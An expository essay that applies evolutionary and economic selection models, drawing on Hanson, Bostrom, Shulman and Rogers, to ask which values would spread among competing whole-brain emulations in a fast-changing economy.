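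Productivity gaps between plants also persist, though they shrink over time. According to Syverson, about 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's lead or deficit typically carries over to the following year. A plant 10 per cent more productive than its industry's average would be 6 to 8 per cent ahead a year later and 1 to 3 per cent ahead after five years.

This matters for how far selection can get. In the earlier example of Petra and Samuel, Petra's lineage had a steady advantage of 0.01 per round, which added up without limit because every copy of Petra was equally willing to be copied. If her advantage had faded as fast as a plant's, it would have added up to between 0.025 and 0.05 in total, however many rounds followed, and the ordinary swings of 0.1 a round would have swamped it. Firms change too much from year to year for selection to accumulate much. (Errors in the data make plants look more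 changeable than they are, so the true figures are probably somewhat better for selection.)

More productive plants are more likely to survive, and Syverson reports that this holds in virtually every country, period and industry studied. However, the market selects for profit. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), separated productivity from profitability by studying makers of simple products, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice, for which the census records physical quantities as well as revenue. Efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, so measures based on revenue had understated their efficiency. Strong demand also helped plants survive, perhaps because they were the only ice plant in the district, and in these data it mattered more for survival than efficiency did. Similarly, an emulated lawyer with loyal clients might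 outlast a faster one.

Among surviving firms, the more profitable or productive ones grow little faster than the rest. Alex Coad found in 2007 that French manufacturers with higher profits grew only slightly faster afterwards, and he suggested treating profit and later growth as unrelated. Giulio Bottazzi and co-authors reported in 2010 that productivity explained little of the difference in growth among French and Italian manufacturers. Syverson's survey, however, reports that shifts of business towards more productive plants contribute substantially to overall productivity growth. Both findings can hold because openings and closures account for part of those shifts, and a weak tendency for more productive plants to gain business can matter in total across thousands of plants even when luck determines how each one fares.

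Selection among firms sometimes becomes fierce, usually some time after a new product appears. The United States had more than 200 car makers around 1909 and about ten by the early 1940s. Steven Klepper's 1996 model explains such shakeouts without any sudden event. A cheaper production process is worth more to a firm that makes more cars, so large firms spend more on improving their processes. Their costs fall and so do prices, until new firms can't enter at a profit and the smaller makers leave. Production is still improving by then, but fewer firms are trying out different kinds of car.

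### Why lineages would compete differently from firms

Emulations would remove the obstacle that Winter identified, because a lineage could behave next year exactly as it did this year. A firm's routines depend on what many people know, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. When Intel built new chip factories, it tried to copy the old ones down to the length of the pipes, because its engineers could not be sure which details mattered. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams of emulations together, so a law office that worked well could reopen in another city the same afternoon with its habits intact.

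If employers could copy workers, a gap of nearly two to one between good and bad producers could hardly last in a trade where only the workforce mattered. But employers can't copy the clients, site or reputation that kept many of the ice plants going. Selection would therefore probably be much sharper among emulated workers than among firms, though still imperfect.

Klepper's point about size might also apply to emulations. In the earlier example of training costs, a lineage with ten copies could charge almost as little as one with a thousand if the skill lasted 50 subjective years, but about twice as much if it lasted only one year. Fast change would then protect lineages that were already large, because they could spread each round of retraining over more copies. This counts against the moving-target claim, which assumes that each new task reopens the contest. To compete, a newcomer would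 have to be suited to the task by temperament, as Omar was, because learning as quickly as the large lineages would not be enough.

### Bostrom's disequilibrium and Hanson's dreamtime

Bostrom describes human nature as being in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that selection has fallen behind. His main evidence is how few children people have. Few men donate to every sperm bank that would accept them, as a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any additional children alive.

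Bostrom thinks that if conditions stopped changing, people might evolve a direct desire for descendants, distinct from the desire for sex or for raising children. They might instead evolve an instinctive aversion to birth control, or cultures that opposed it might spread first. He cites the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that rejects birth control, whose women have had nine children on average. By contrast, university-educated women had 35 per cent fewer descendants than women with less than seven years of schooling.

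If daughters always had the same education as their mothers, a 35 per cent difference in reproduction per generation would cut a group to about an eighth of its relative size in five generations. But they don't always, and universities fill places with the children of people who never attended one. As with firms, a large difference in reproduction has little effect because inheritance is unreliable.

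Bostrom thinks that dancing and self-decoration, which people already practiced in the Stone Age, may have served as hard-to-fake evidence of strength or health. He therefore does not treat every impractical habit as a sign of disequilibrium.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls our era a "dreamtime" in which people behave less adaptively than ever before. By adaptive he means behaviour that tends to leave more descendants or helps a culture spread. He gives several possible reasons for the change. We rely more on abstract thinking, which he believes evolved more to impress others than to make good decisions. We still show off through art, talk and politics as foragers did, without noticing that it now brings us fewer benefits. We also have weak defences against foods, drugs, games and propaganda that appeal to our instincts more strongly than anything our ancestors met.

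All these habits have disadvantages, and Hanson offers two explanations of why selection has not removed them. He argues that farming changed life faster than genes could adapt, and that industry now changes it faster than even culture can. He also argues that wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. Rapid change and wealth arrived together for humans, so industrial history can't easily show which mattered more. The distinction matters a great deal for emulations, because subsistence wages would remove the wealth but not the rapid change. Hanson expects emulations to be better adapted to their world than we are to ours, which suggests that he thinks wealth explains much of our maladaptation.

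### The four quantities in cultural drift

Hanson has since developed the idea into a theory of cultural drift that is much gloomier than the book. He illustrates it with corporate culture in Ivan's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. If a company requires everybody to document their work in a certain way, no employee can prosper by trying a different way. The rule can improve only if companies with different rules compete. Hanson says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones, which suggests to him that competition between corporate cultures matters more than improvement inside them.

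Ivan objected that cultures have no such clear borders. In the companies where he had worked, the finance department might have had more in common with other companies' finance departments than with the engineers in its own company. Hanson agreed that the relevant border varies by behaviour. He worries most about norms that people enforce on a very large scale, such as those about marriage, schooling and government.

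The blog post *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car that must stay on a winding road. Whether the car stays on the road depends on its speed, the bends, the driver's eyesight and the grip of the tyres, and it will crash if enough of these get worse. The post names four quantities for cultures and argues that all four have worsened.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, under one worldwide elite culture |
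| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease often finished off failing cultures | Mainly differences in birth rates, which take centuries to act |
| Environmental change | The world economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
| Internal drift | Each generation tried to live as the last one had | Activists and youth movements try to change norms |

The post describes a problem with shared norms, not with technology or business practice, where individuals and firms can experiment freely and innovation is faster than ever.

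Three of the quantities correspond to terms in the moving-optimum model, where the lag equals the speed of change times the weakness of selection, divided by the heritable variation. By Hanson's figures, the economy now changes 50 times faster than in 1700, which alone would multiply the lag by 50. This estimate is rough, because each doubling of output need not move the best marriage customs by the same amount.

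Internal drift, or random change in individuals, helps a population in the biological model because it supplies the variation that selection uses. In Hanson's account, random change does harm because it happens to one worldwide culture instead of many small ones. When 100,000 villages each change a little at random, some improve, and the rest can copy them or be displaced. If there is only one worldwide culture, it can't be compared with others, and its mistakes accumulate.

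Hanson expects population to peak and then fall, innovation to dry up with it, and insular groups with large families to take over. The Amish, for example, number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every 20 years for over a century. At that rate they would reach eight billion in just under 300 years. But Hanson thinks they too would grow rich, merge into a single culture and decline. On his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he warned in 2026 that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless someone finds a gentler way of driving adaptation than mass death and fragmentation. Selection would operate throughout this cycle without ever reaching equilibrium.

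### What critics say

Ivan afterwards wrote *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, in which he accepts that the modern world has an extremely maladapted monoculture but does not trust the forecast of collapse. Hanson relies on growth models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and Charles Jones, whose paper Hanson cites, wrote that its results "are not a forecast". Ivan also quotes the cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answered that Boyd probably did not know the economics literature.

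In the interview, Ivan suggested that a low-fertility mainstream culture might survive indefinitely on converts, since the children of large, strict religious families often join it. European cities similarly survived for centuries on migrants from the countryside. Hanson replied that this can work only while the mainstream is big and attractive enough to draw people in.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, questions whether the drift he describes is a malfunction. If liberal cultures stop having children and the Amish replace them, selection is working as it always has. Hanson asks his audience to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he fears, such as liberality and innovation, are losses by the standards of people inside ours. The objection seems right about what makes the outcome bad. It does not affect whether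 selection has fallen behind, since a culture about to lose most of its share is by definition far from equilibrium.

In a comment on a later post of Hanson's, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a reader complains that he uses "adaptive" in several senses. A culture might be good at spreading itself, at getting its members to have children, or (if its members are machines) at making money for their owners. Capitalist culture has spread very well but has done badly at getting its members to have children. For emulations, these senses would nearly coincide, because a lineage that earned more would usually have more copies, and the copies would carry its values. The senses would differ only where emulations persuaded members of other lineages to change their minds.

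The most basic disagreement is about what happens to a culture that is badly suited to its surroundings. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, propose that when migration or economic change left people with unsuitable customs, the mismatch itself triggered cultural evolution, as parents passed on adapted habits, neighbours borrowed from one another, and groups with better-suited customs grew. They test this against differences between societies in folklore, music, norms and attitudes, and report that the evidence supports it.

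On that view, rapid change starts the process that Hanson thinks rapid change has helped to break. But Galor and colleagues explain differences that built up over all of human history, so their evidence does not show how well the process works when the economy doubles every 20 years. Their evidence also supports a prediction that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are more culturally diverse, which suggests that differences in diversity can last a very long time.

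### Emulations judged by the same four quantities

Ivan asked whether artificial intelligence would make the problem irrelevant. Hanson answered that machines would multiply until they earned only subsistence wages, and that this would probably fix one of the four quantities, which might not be enough. He was speaking of AI in general, but the reasoning applies at least as well to emulations, and his earlier work allows a more detailed answer.

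He thinks only **selection pressure** would improve. Rich societies can keep expensive customs for generations, but in the lawyers' example a new copy of Ines earns $91 a day and costs $90 to run. A habit that took 2 per cent of her income would leave her unable to repay the loan that paid for her creation. Only lineages that lived off property would have anything like our spare income.

This pressure acts on individuals, though, and may not affect traits they all share. Suppose all the lawyers in a city believe that nobody should work on Sundays, while their hardware costs the same every day. They must now cover a week's costs of $637 with 84 working hours instead of 98, so their fee rises from $6.50 to $7.58 an hour, and clients pay it. No lineage loses share to another, so the belief survives even in an economy where overspending by 2 per cent would ruin an individual. It would be in danger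 only if lawyers elsewhere worked all week and could take the clients.

Variety therefore matters a good deal, and Hanson sounds less sure than he used to be about how much there would be. In the book he expected emulation cultures to be more fragmented than ours in some important ways, with separate cultures at different speeds. In the interview he said that AIs might have no more variety than we do. Distance might also increase variety. At a thousand times human speed, the tenth of a second that a signal needs to go round the earth feels like 100 seconds. That rules out ordinary conversation between distant cities, but people exchanging messages with a two-minute delay could easily end up with the same opinions.

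Emulations would have one source of variety that peasants lacked. When war or famine destroyed a village's way of life, it was gone. But a thousand emulations who had lived together under different customs could be archived and all restarted at once. At $90 each per subjective day, running them would cost $90,000 a subjective day. Someone would have to pay for that, probably a firm that thought the old customs might save it money.

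Hanson told Ivan that **environmental change** would plausibly be even faster for AIs than for us. That is true of emulations in calendar time, but cultures change at the speed their members live, and a typical emulation would experience about 83 years between doublings of the economy. By Hanson's measure, its world would change a quarter as fast as ours and about 12 times faster than the world of 1700. If cultures kept up in 1700 and are failing to keep up now, emulations would fall between the two, but nearer to us.

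**Internal drift** is harder to judge. Hanson warned that minds modelled on ours might inherit our admiration for people who set out to change society. But he blames much of our drift on youth movements, which began after high schools gathered teenagers together around 1900, and he says that in his surveys the young have won at least three-quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old. Employers would mostly copy experienced adults, so an emulation economy would have very few teenagers. He also suggests in the book that poverty might return emulations to the conservative values of farmers. Still, the era would last one or two thousand subjective years, long enough for even a cautious culture to drift if nothing corrects it.

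All of this assumes that emulations can set their own norms. *Our Big Oops* says that emulations would add to cultural selection only if they were free to develop their cultures independently of human ones. In a later, more hopeful post, Hanson describes two ways people might prevent this. They might grow so fond of the new minds that they protect them from the market, as they now protect children, or fear them so much that they require them to keep to human values. He hopes people will instead see artificial minds as neither sacred nor satanic, and so let capitalism shape them. The commenter who complained about the word "adaptive" asked why anyone would want this, since the obvious adaptation for such a culture would be to do without humans.

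Hanson's hope depends on markets being good at selecting cultures, and the evidence from firms is mixed. Markets close bad firms but are slow to enlarge good ones, partly because good firms are hard to reproduce. Copying whole teams of emulations exactly would remove that difficulty, so commercial selection might work much better on emulations' cultures than it has on human cultures.

If people instead tied emulations to human norms, emulations would keep nearly the same shared rules throughout the era, while competition kept selecting among them on everything the rules didn't cover. A change in human attitudes that took 20 calendar years would take 20,000 subjective years for emulations, and Hanson expects the whole era to be over in two calendar years.

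## Values that constant change would reward and values it would only spare

Marta, the lawyer who spends her spare dollar a day on concerts, lost half her share of the profession every month while the work stayed the same. Suppose the work instead changes once a month. Each month's cases suit either Marta's temperament or that of Ines, her frugal rival, and the better-suited lawyer earns up to $5 a day more, with every amount equally likely. Lenders finance new posts for whichever lineage can repay more. Because of the concerts, Marta's lineage wins the new posts only when the work favours her by more than a dollar a day, which happens in four months out of ten. But the profession doubles every month, so a single win gives her lineage at least half of all the posts, however few it had before. Her share fluctuates around an average of 40 per cent, so the love of concerts seems to benefit from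 change.

Then somebody scans a lawyer who is exactly like Marta but doesn't care for music. In every month that suits Marta, this twin can repay a dollar more and so gets the posts. Marta never wins again, and her share halves every month as it did before. Change had preserved her taste for concerts without ever giving it an advantage.

Whether constant change rewards a value can be tested by comparing a lineage that has the value with an otherwise identical one that lacks it, in an economy that never stops changing. If the lineage with the value gains share, change rewards the value, provided the advantage would disappear if inventions stopped. Reliable lawyers, for example, would gain share even in an economy without inventions. If the lineage with the value loses share, change at most spares the value, either because no otherwise identical lineage without it has appeared or because luck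 outweighs the disadvantage for a while.

### Finding out for oneself or copying others

Curiosity is an obvious candidate for reward, because a new method is useless until somebody looks into it. But most people learn new methods from colleagues without investigating themselves. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out when each habit is advantageous. He imagined an animal, the "snerdwump", whose environment has two possible states. Each state suits a different behaviour, which raises an animal's reproductive success by b, while the other behaviour lowers it by b. In each generation there is a chance u of an upheaval, after which the two states are equally likely.

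Some snerdwumps investigate the environment themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a fraction c of the benefit, so they gain b × (1 − c). The others copy a random member of the previous generation, here at no cost. To see how they do, follow a copier's behaviour back from model to model until the chain reaches an investigator. If a share p of the population copies, the investigator lived t generations ago with probability p^(t−1) × (1 − p). The behaviour is still worth b if there has been no upheaval since, which has probability (1 − u)^t, and otherwise it is worth nothing on average. Adding up over every possible t gives a copier's expected gain:

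b × (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

When copiers are rare, they get nearly up-to-date information for nothing and do better than investigators, provided upheavals are rare enough. When everyone copies, nobody is watching the environment and the information is worthless. The mix comes to rest where both habits do equally well, at p = 1 − (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)c). If investigating costs 30 per cent of the benefit, the resting shares are:

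| Chance of an upheaval per generation | Copiers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 74% | 26% |
| 20% | 42% | 58% |
| 30% or more | 0% | 100% |

In Rogers's model, constant change rewards curiosity, but only until investigators do no better than copiers. The mix then stays stable although the environment keeps changing, because if copiers became more common, their information would go stale and investigators would do better again. The moving-target claim holds that constant change prevents values from settling, but in this model the share of curiosity settles because the rate of change is constant.

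Rogers also found that copying leaves the population no better off at equilibrium, because copiers do only as well as investigators, who do as well as they would without copiers. Aoki and Feldman (2014) reviewed eleven models in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* and found that this "Rogers' paradox" often disappears under other assumptions. For instance, a population of animals that copy first, and investigate only if the copied behaviour fails, does better than a population of investigators.

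The models agree more closely on what happens as change speeds up. In one of them, investigating kills one animal in ten, the wrong behaviour kills half of those that adopt it, and every change produces conditions new to every animal. Investigators take over completely if changes come every six generations or more often. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) similarly concluded from their earlier models that selection favours sticking to copied behaviour when learning alone carries a high fitness penalty or is unreliable, and the environment is variable, "but not too variable". When change is very slow, inborn behaviour does best because it avoids even the fitness penalty of copying. In simulations that Aoki and Feldman describe, investigating won when the intervals between changes were short, copying when they were intermediate, and inborn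 behaviour when they were long.

One exception is a model in which the environment changed twice in every generation, yet the best strategy was still to copy first and investigate later. The same two changes came at the same ages in each generation, so the behaviour of the old suited the conditions the young would soon face.

For emulations, the relevant interval is measured in subjective time. On Hanson's growth figures, their methods would improve at most about a fifth as fast per subjective year as ours do. If so, the models suggest that an emulation economy would reward curiosity less than ours does and give a larger share to people content to do what their colleagues do. A burst of discovery by copied researchers would raise the reward for curiosity while it lasted.

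Copying a mind also differs from copying a behaviour. A snerdwump that imitates an investigator gets the behaviour but stays incurious. If an employer makes a thousand copies of Ines after she has mastered a new filing system, they all know the system and share the curiosity that led her to study it. Curiosity could therefore spread well beyond its share in Rogers's model, as long as other lawyers find the system hard to learn. If Ines could teach it to rivals in an afternoon, incurious lawyers would get the benefit too, and his model would apply again.

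The case that constant change would reward readiness to retrain is weaker. Where thousands of copies share the cost of training, short-lived skills barely raise wages, so a willing student earns little extra. An employer with an archive also need not persuade a ninety-year-old lawyer to give up her old habits, because he can restart the copy saved when she was thirty and train that one. Hanson expected something like this if emulated minds turned out to lose their ability to learn after a few hundred or a thousand years. The employer needs a lineage that consents to this, which depends more on accepting replacement than on enjoying school.

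### How people copy when conditions change

Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, tested a version of Rogers's model on 4,800 people recruited online. They ran 180 simulations, each with 40 generations of 40 simulated animals, and a participant made the decision for each animal. The task was to judge whether a screen of 80 dots had more blue or more yellow dots. The right answer switched every ten generations.

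Each animal inherited one of two genes. Participants whose animal had the investigating gene saw the dots for a second, which pilot tests had shown was long enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, but investigating reduced the animal's number of offspring. Participants whose animal had the copying gene saw only earlier participants' choices, either one person's choice or all 40 choices from the previous generation.

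The people who saw 40 choices did better than those who saw one choice when conditions were stable, but worse just after a switch. Nine generations after a switch, 90 per cent of them answered correctly, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw one. Immediately after a switch, the figures were 11 and 29 per cent. The copying gene's share of the population then fell by 46 percentage points where participants saw 40 choices, and by 16 where they saw one. Most people followed the majority very closely, so a large sample of out-of-date opinions misled them more than a single one did.

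In some simulations, copiers could also pay to see the dots. They rarely did in stable periods, but did much more often one generation after a switch, when they could see that their predecessors disagreed. This reduced the fall to 34 points. About 5 per cent of participants went against the social information more often than not, and Morgan and colleagues think these people helped by keeping the unpopular answer in circulation until it was right again.

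That does not show that contrary people would gain share. An animal whose participant answered correctly tended to have more offspring, but the offspring inherited only the gene for copying or investigating, and new participants made their decisions. A contrary temperament could therefore help an animal reproduce without being passed on. Someone who always opposed the majority would have been right just after each switch but wrong for most of the time until the next, so constant contrariness would probably fail the test with the twin. Checking for oneself when colleagues start to disagree would do better.

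In the simulations of *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, learners in more variable environments came to give less weight to what others did and more to what others earned. Employers would presumably know what each lineage earned, so they could do the same without being curious.

### Gambling with copies

Suppose legal clients want to fight in court in some periods and to settle in others, at random and with equal probability. A lineage of litigators doubles when clients want to fight and shrinks to 40% of its size when they want to settle. A lineage of mediators does the reverse. A lineage of generalists grows by 10% in either case.

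The litigators' lineage shrinks in the long run, even though its average growth factor, (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, is higher than the generalists' 1.1. Growth multiplies, so a good period followed by a bad one leaves the lineage at 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its starting size. Its long-run growth factor per period is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89.

| | One period of each kind | Long-run growth per period | 100 copies after ten periods of each kind |
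|---|---|---|---|
| Litigators only | 0.8 | 0.89 | 11 |
| Generalists only | 1.21 | 1.1 | 673 |
| Half litigators and half mediators, rebalanced every period | 1.44 | 1.2 | 3,834 |

An owner who holds both kinds of specialist in equal numbers gets 1.2 in every period, whatever clients want. To keep this up, she has to replace a third of the workforce each period to restore equal numbers. If she never rebalanced, both halves would dwindle just as the litigators do. A human law firm could hardly replace a third of its staff every period, but a firm of emulations could switch its hardware from litigators to mediators overnight. On these figures, the equal mix of specialists beats the generalists as long as switching wastes less than about 22 per cent of the value moved.

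Cheap copying may reward diversified owners rather than the flexible minds we would expect it to reward. If a law firm starts every period with half litigators and half mediators, its mix of temperaments stays the same while the demand for work swings, so even rigid litigators keep their share. Flexibility would still help if an invention created work that suited nobody in the firm's archive, or if it hurt both litigators and mediators.

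The example also shows which attitude to risk would spread. Hanson says in a footnote to his 1994 essay that selection should favour people who are roughly neutral about risk over the long term, which implies roughly logarithmic values over short independent periods. Someone with logarithmic values cares about proportions, so doubling her money would please her as much as losing half of it would hurt, whether she had $1,000 or $1 million. She would rank the three strategies by the average logarithm of their growth, which is −0.11 for the litigators, 0.10 for the generalists and 0.18 for the rebalanced pair. This ranking matches their order of long-run growth. If she could choose only litigators and generalists, she would put about a sixth of her wealth into litigators, raising her growth from 1.1 to about 1.109. A more timid twin would miss this gain, and a bolder one who bet everything on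 litigators would see her wealth shrink. If demand never varied, there would be no such bets, and these differences in attitude to risk would not matter.

A rich lineage with logarithmic values can take large risks with individual copies. Suppose a new copy costs $1,000 and has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a business worth $30,000, for an average return of $1,500. A lineage with $1 million should keep making this bet, but a lone emulation with $2,000 should refuse it, because she would usually lose half of what she owned.

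Nineteen of the twenty copies would fail, and Hanson expected failed copies to run out of money and be evicted from their brains and bodies. Many people would regard that as death. Others might think it no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because only the experiences since the last copying would be lost. Hanson thought selection would favor the second view.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter their software to mimic drugs or neurosurgery, then keep the copies that did best and delete the rest. It could repeat this with the copies it kept, and improvements that worked only on its own members would give it a lead that others could not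 imitate.

Shulman also describes a simpler use for self-sacrifice. An employer saves the state of a worker at her freshest, starts a copy for each short task and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour, but calls it a one-off gain. The method would be just as useful if technology stopped changing. Experiments on teaching and software are useful only while there is something left to discover, so willingness to be experimented on is the clearer case of a value that change rewards.

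Selection might quickly find people with such views. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that he dies. But the survey asked about a single successor. Some people who expect to survive the trip might still object to being one of nineteen failures.

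### Leisure, art, friendship and play

Bostrom lists activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship and sport. The tastes behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", his scenario of conscious drudgery, these tastes no longer help, and the workers who leave the most copies are those willing to work without a break, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but he argues that we have no good reason to be confident it won't happen.

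Hanson expects selection to remove only the "frills" that do not pay their way, so leisure would survive if it raised output by more than it cost. Shulman's trick of saving a worker at her freshest would make rest much cheaper. Ruth could take a weekend off, at a cost of $180 in hardware, and her employer could save her on Monday morning and start a thousand copies from that state. Each copy would remember the weekend and feel rested, though hardly any would live long enough to take another. The weekend would have cost 18 cents per copy.

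Friendship has a better chance of lasting where colleagues work well together because they like one another, since an employer who copied the whole team would copy their friendships too. A friendship with someone in another trade would take up time without helping the work.

Art and play might survive because they impress people. A poem or a joke might be a hard-to-fake signal of a good mind, as dancing may have signaled strength or health in the Stone Age. Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons to doubt it.

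- Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and copies would not need any.
- Direct inspection of a mind might prove its qualities more cheaply than any performance.
- A costly signal need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and Bostrom compares a future signal to a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

Constant change might weaken the second of these doubts. A certificate in last year's software is weak evidence of how well someone will do next year's work, so an employer could want evidence of general quickness, which wit and improvisation provide. But the employer could get better evidence by giving a copy of each candidate a week of the new work and seeing who did it best. Wit shown in an interview would add almost nothing to the results of that trial.

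### Profits and slack as shelters

People with tastes that fail the test could still indulge them if they had income that competition had not eliminated, and innovation would create some. Suppose Ines finds a method that doubles her drafting speed while rivals still charge $6.50 for an hour of ordinary work. Each copy of her can then earn $182 a day. Subtracting $91 for running costs and loan repayments leaves an innovation rent of $91 a day.

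If every copy of Ines could copy herself, the copies would undercut one another until an ordinary hour's work cost $3.25, and clients would get the whole benefit. Shulman points out that a lineage with shared and stable values could make fewer copies and keep the profit. It would not need patents or courts, which would have trouble stopping piracy when labour made up so much of every firm's costs. Shulman assumes that the lineage would spend the money on further experiments "or other projects", which could include concerts.

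The protection this gives depends on how long rivals take to catch up. If they take ten subjective years, each copy of Ines can save about $332,000. With interest at the economy's growth rate, these savings would yield about $7.60 a day for as long as the investment lasted, even after the rent had ended. Her wages cover her other costs, so she could spend this income on a concert every evening.

She would still lose ground if she spent the interest. Her capital would stay the same while the economy doubled every 83 subjective years, so her share of all wealth would halve with each doubling. A twin who put the interest into new experiments would also be more likely to find the next method. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing to competitors, and both apply here. Emulations who keep their pleasures may run out of resources and die out, or their numbers may hold steady while they become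 an ever smaller part of the whole. He doubts that they could protect their property from more efficient competitors forever. Even if they could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

Rents can help the spared values survive because they go to whoever makes a discovery, whatever else that person cares about. A lover of music may be as likely as a miser to earn the next one, so a steady supply of inventions would keep giving money to people whose tastes competition had not favored. But in any one trade, this would protect them only part of the time. If a trade saw an important invention every 50 years and rivals needed ten years to copy it, someone would be earning a rent in only one year out of five.

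Slack is the broader term for income or resources beyond what survival in competition requires, and rents are only one source of it. Scott Alexander has argued in an essay that slack can be productive. He imagines animals that need three parts before an eye works, each of which requires extra food. Under fierce competition, an animal with one part loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve. Under milder competition, animals with an unfinished eye can survive until the other parts appear.

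By this reasoning, some play might pay for itself, because people who fiddle with things for fun sometimes discover what nobody was looking for. Suppose play takes 2 per cent of the working day, which costs $1.80 in hardware, or $657 a year. If a discovery is worth $332,000 to each copy, as Ines's was, play would break even if it led to one such discovery every 500 years or so, which a playful lineage might well manage.

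Not every member of the lineage needs to play, though. If one copy in a hundred plays and tells the others what she finds, the lineage spends a hundredth as much time on play and may lose very little of the benefit. A taste for play could then spread through the whole economy even if 99 in 100 of the people who had it spent their days on work such as drafting contracts.

Shulman mainly worries that competition would push lineages into altering minds in dangerous ways. When wages are close to subsistence, a small gain in productivity lets one lineage expand enormously, and falling slightly behind can push another below subsistence. A new copy of Ines, for example, has only a dollar a day left after her $90 running costs. If a rival lineage became 2 per cent more productive and cut its fees to its own costs, Ines would earn about $89.20 and could not pay for her hardware. If the rival's gain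 came from a software change that risked madness or altered values, Ines would have to accept the same change or find money elsewhere. After many such changes, the population might consist of minds in which earlier generations would see nothing of value.

Such alterations would also remove what protected Marta's taste for concerts at the start. Her taste survived because nobody had found a lawyer just like her but indifferent to music. A firm that could edit minds would not have to look for one. It could edit thousands of copies of Marta, delete those whose legal work suffered, and keep any that no longer cared about concerts but drafted as well as before.

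## What could bring selection to rest

Selection among emulations would not stop just because lenders had compared everyone in an archive, since a firm that can edit minds can always produce another variant to try. It might stop if inventors ran out of discoveries, if one lineage took over a trade, if somebody prevented change, or if other minds replaced emulations. In each case the mix of values would stop changing, but not always because nothing available could do better. Sometimes an obstacle would be holding the mix in place, as the law of one new copy a year kept the split between Ruths and Omars even, and the mix would start to change again once the obstacle was gone.

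### The end of innovation

In his book, Hanson argues that growth has to end eventually. He calculates that another million years of growth at the last century's rate would multiply the economy by 10^3,000, which he thinks is physically impossible, at least for anything that minds like ours could value. (This figure is conservative, since doubling every 15 years would give about 10^20,000.) Once all the matter within reach had been turned into advanced machinery, the economy could grow only through better designs. The number of possible designs is practically unlimited, but useful improvements would become astronomically rarer. Hanson expects art and entertainment to reach a similar limit, perhaps a little later, because a human-like mind can enjoy only so much extra detail.

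Behaviour could then catch up, since the lag in the moving-optimum model shrinks as change slows. Hanson expects our distant descendants' behaviour to be "nearly locally optimal" for ensuring that similar behaviour continues, and their living standards to be near subsistence, unless governments everywhere controlled reproduction. That would be at least very close to a selection equilibrium. It might not be an exact one, since Lenski's bacteria were still improving slightly after 60,000 generations in constant conditions.

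All this is very far off. Hanson writes of millions or billions of years, and expects the next era only to begin moving in that direction. An economy that doubled every month would reach the limits much sooner, because it would grow by a factor of 10^3,000 in about 830 calendar years if nothing slowed it. But 830 years is hundreds of times longer than the one or two years of the first emulation era.

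Also, "locally optimal" means only that no small change would help. Hanson expects distance to split our descendants into many local cultures, because a signal from a far galaxy might take a billion years to arrive, while musical fashions change in ten. Each culture could settle on different values, and a traveller from one might do better than the natives of another.

Selection might not come to rest even if invention ended. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that competitors can't always be ranked, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Suppose some emulated lawyers threaten lawsuits they would never bring, others settle every claim to avoid trouble, and others investigate before they answer. Bluffers do well when settlers are common, and investigators do well when bluffers are common. But once bluffers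 are rare, investigating is wasted effort, so settlers become common again, followed by bluffers. Depending on the exact rewards, the three types may approach a steady mix or keep cycling indefinitely, even if the software and the laws never change.

### When one lineage holds a trade

If identical copies of Ines filled every post in contract law, there would be no differences for selection to act on. How soon this happened would depend on how strictly employers chose. If Ines started as one of 1,000 equally common lineages and grew 1 per cent faster than the rest in each selection round, she would need about 1,400 rounds to pass 99.9 per cent of the profession. With a 10 per cent advantage she would need about 140. An employer who rented all his hardware to the best lineage would need only one round.

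After that, as Hanson noted, values could change only through ageing and hardship. But selection would have halted without reaching equilibrium if a better lawyer had not yet been scanned.

Hanson thought the first uploads might be hard to replace. They would have more experience and lower costs than latecomers, and a record that employers could check, so billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. He argued that slowing the technology down would strengthen this advantage and increase inequality, because hardware would be cheaper by the time the first uploads were made, so they could be copied more widely and run faster.

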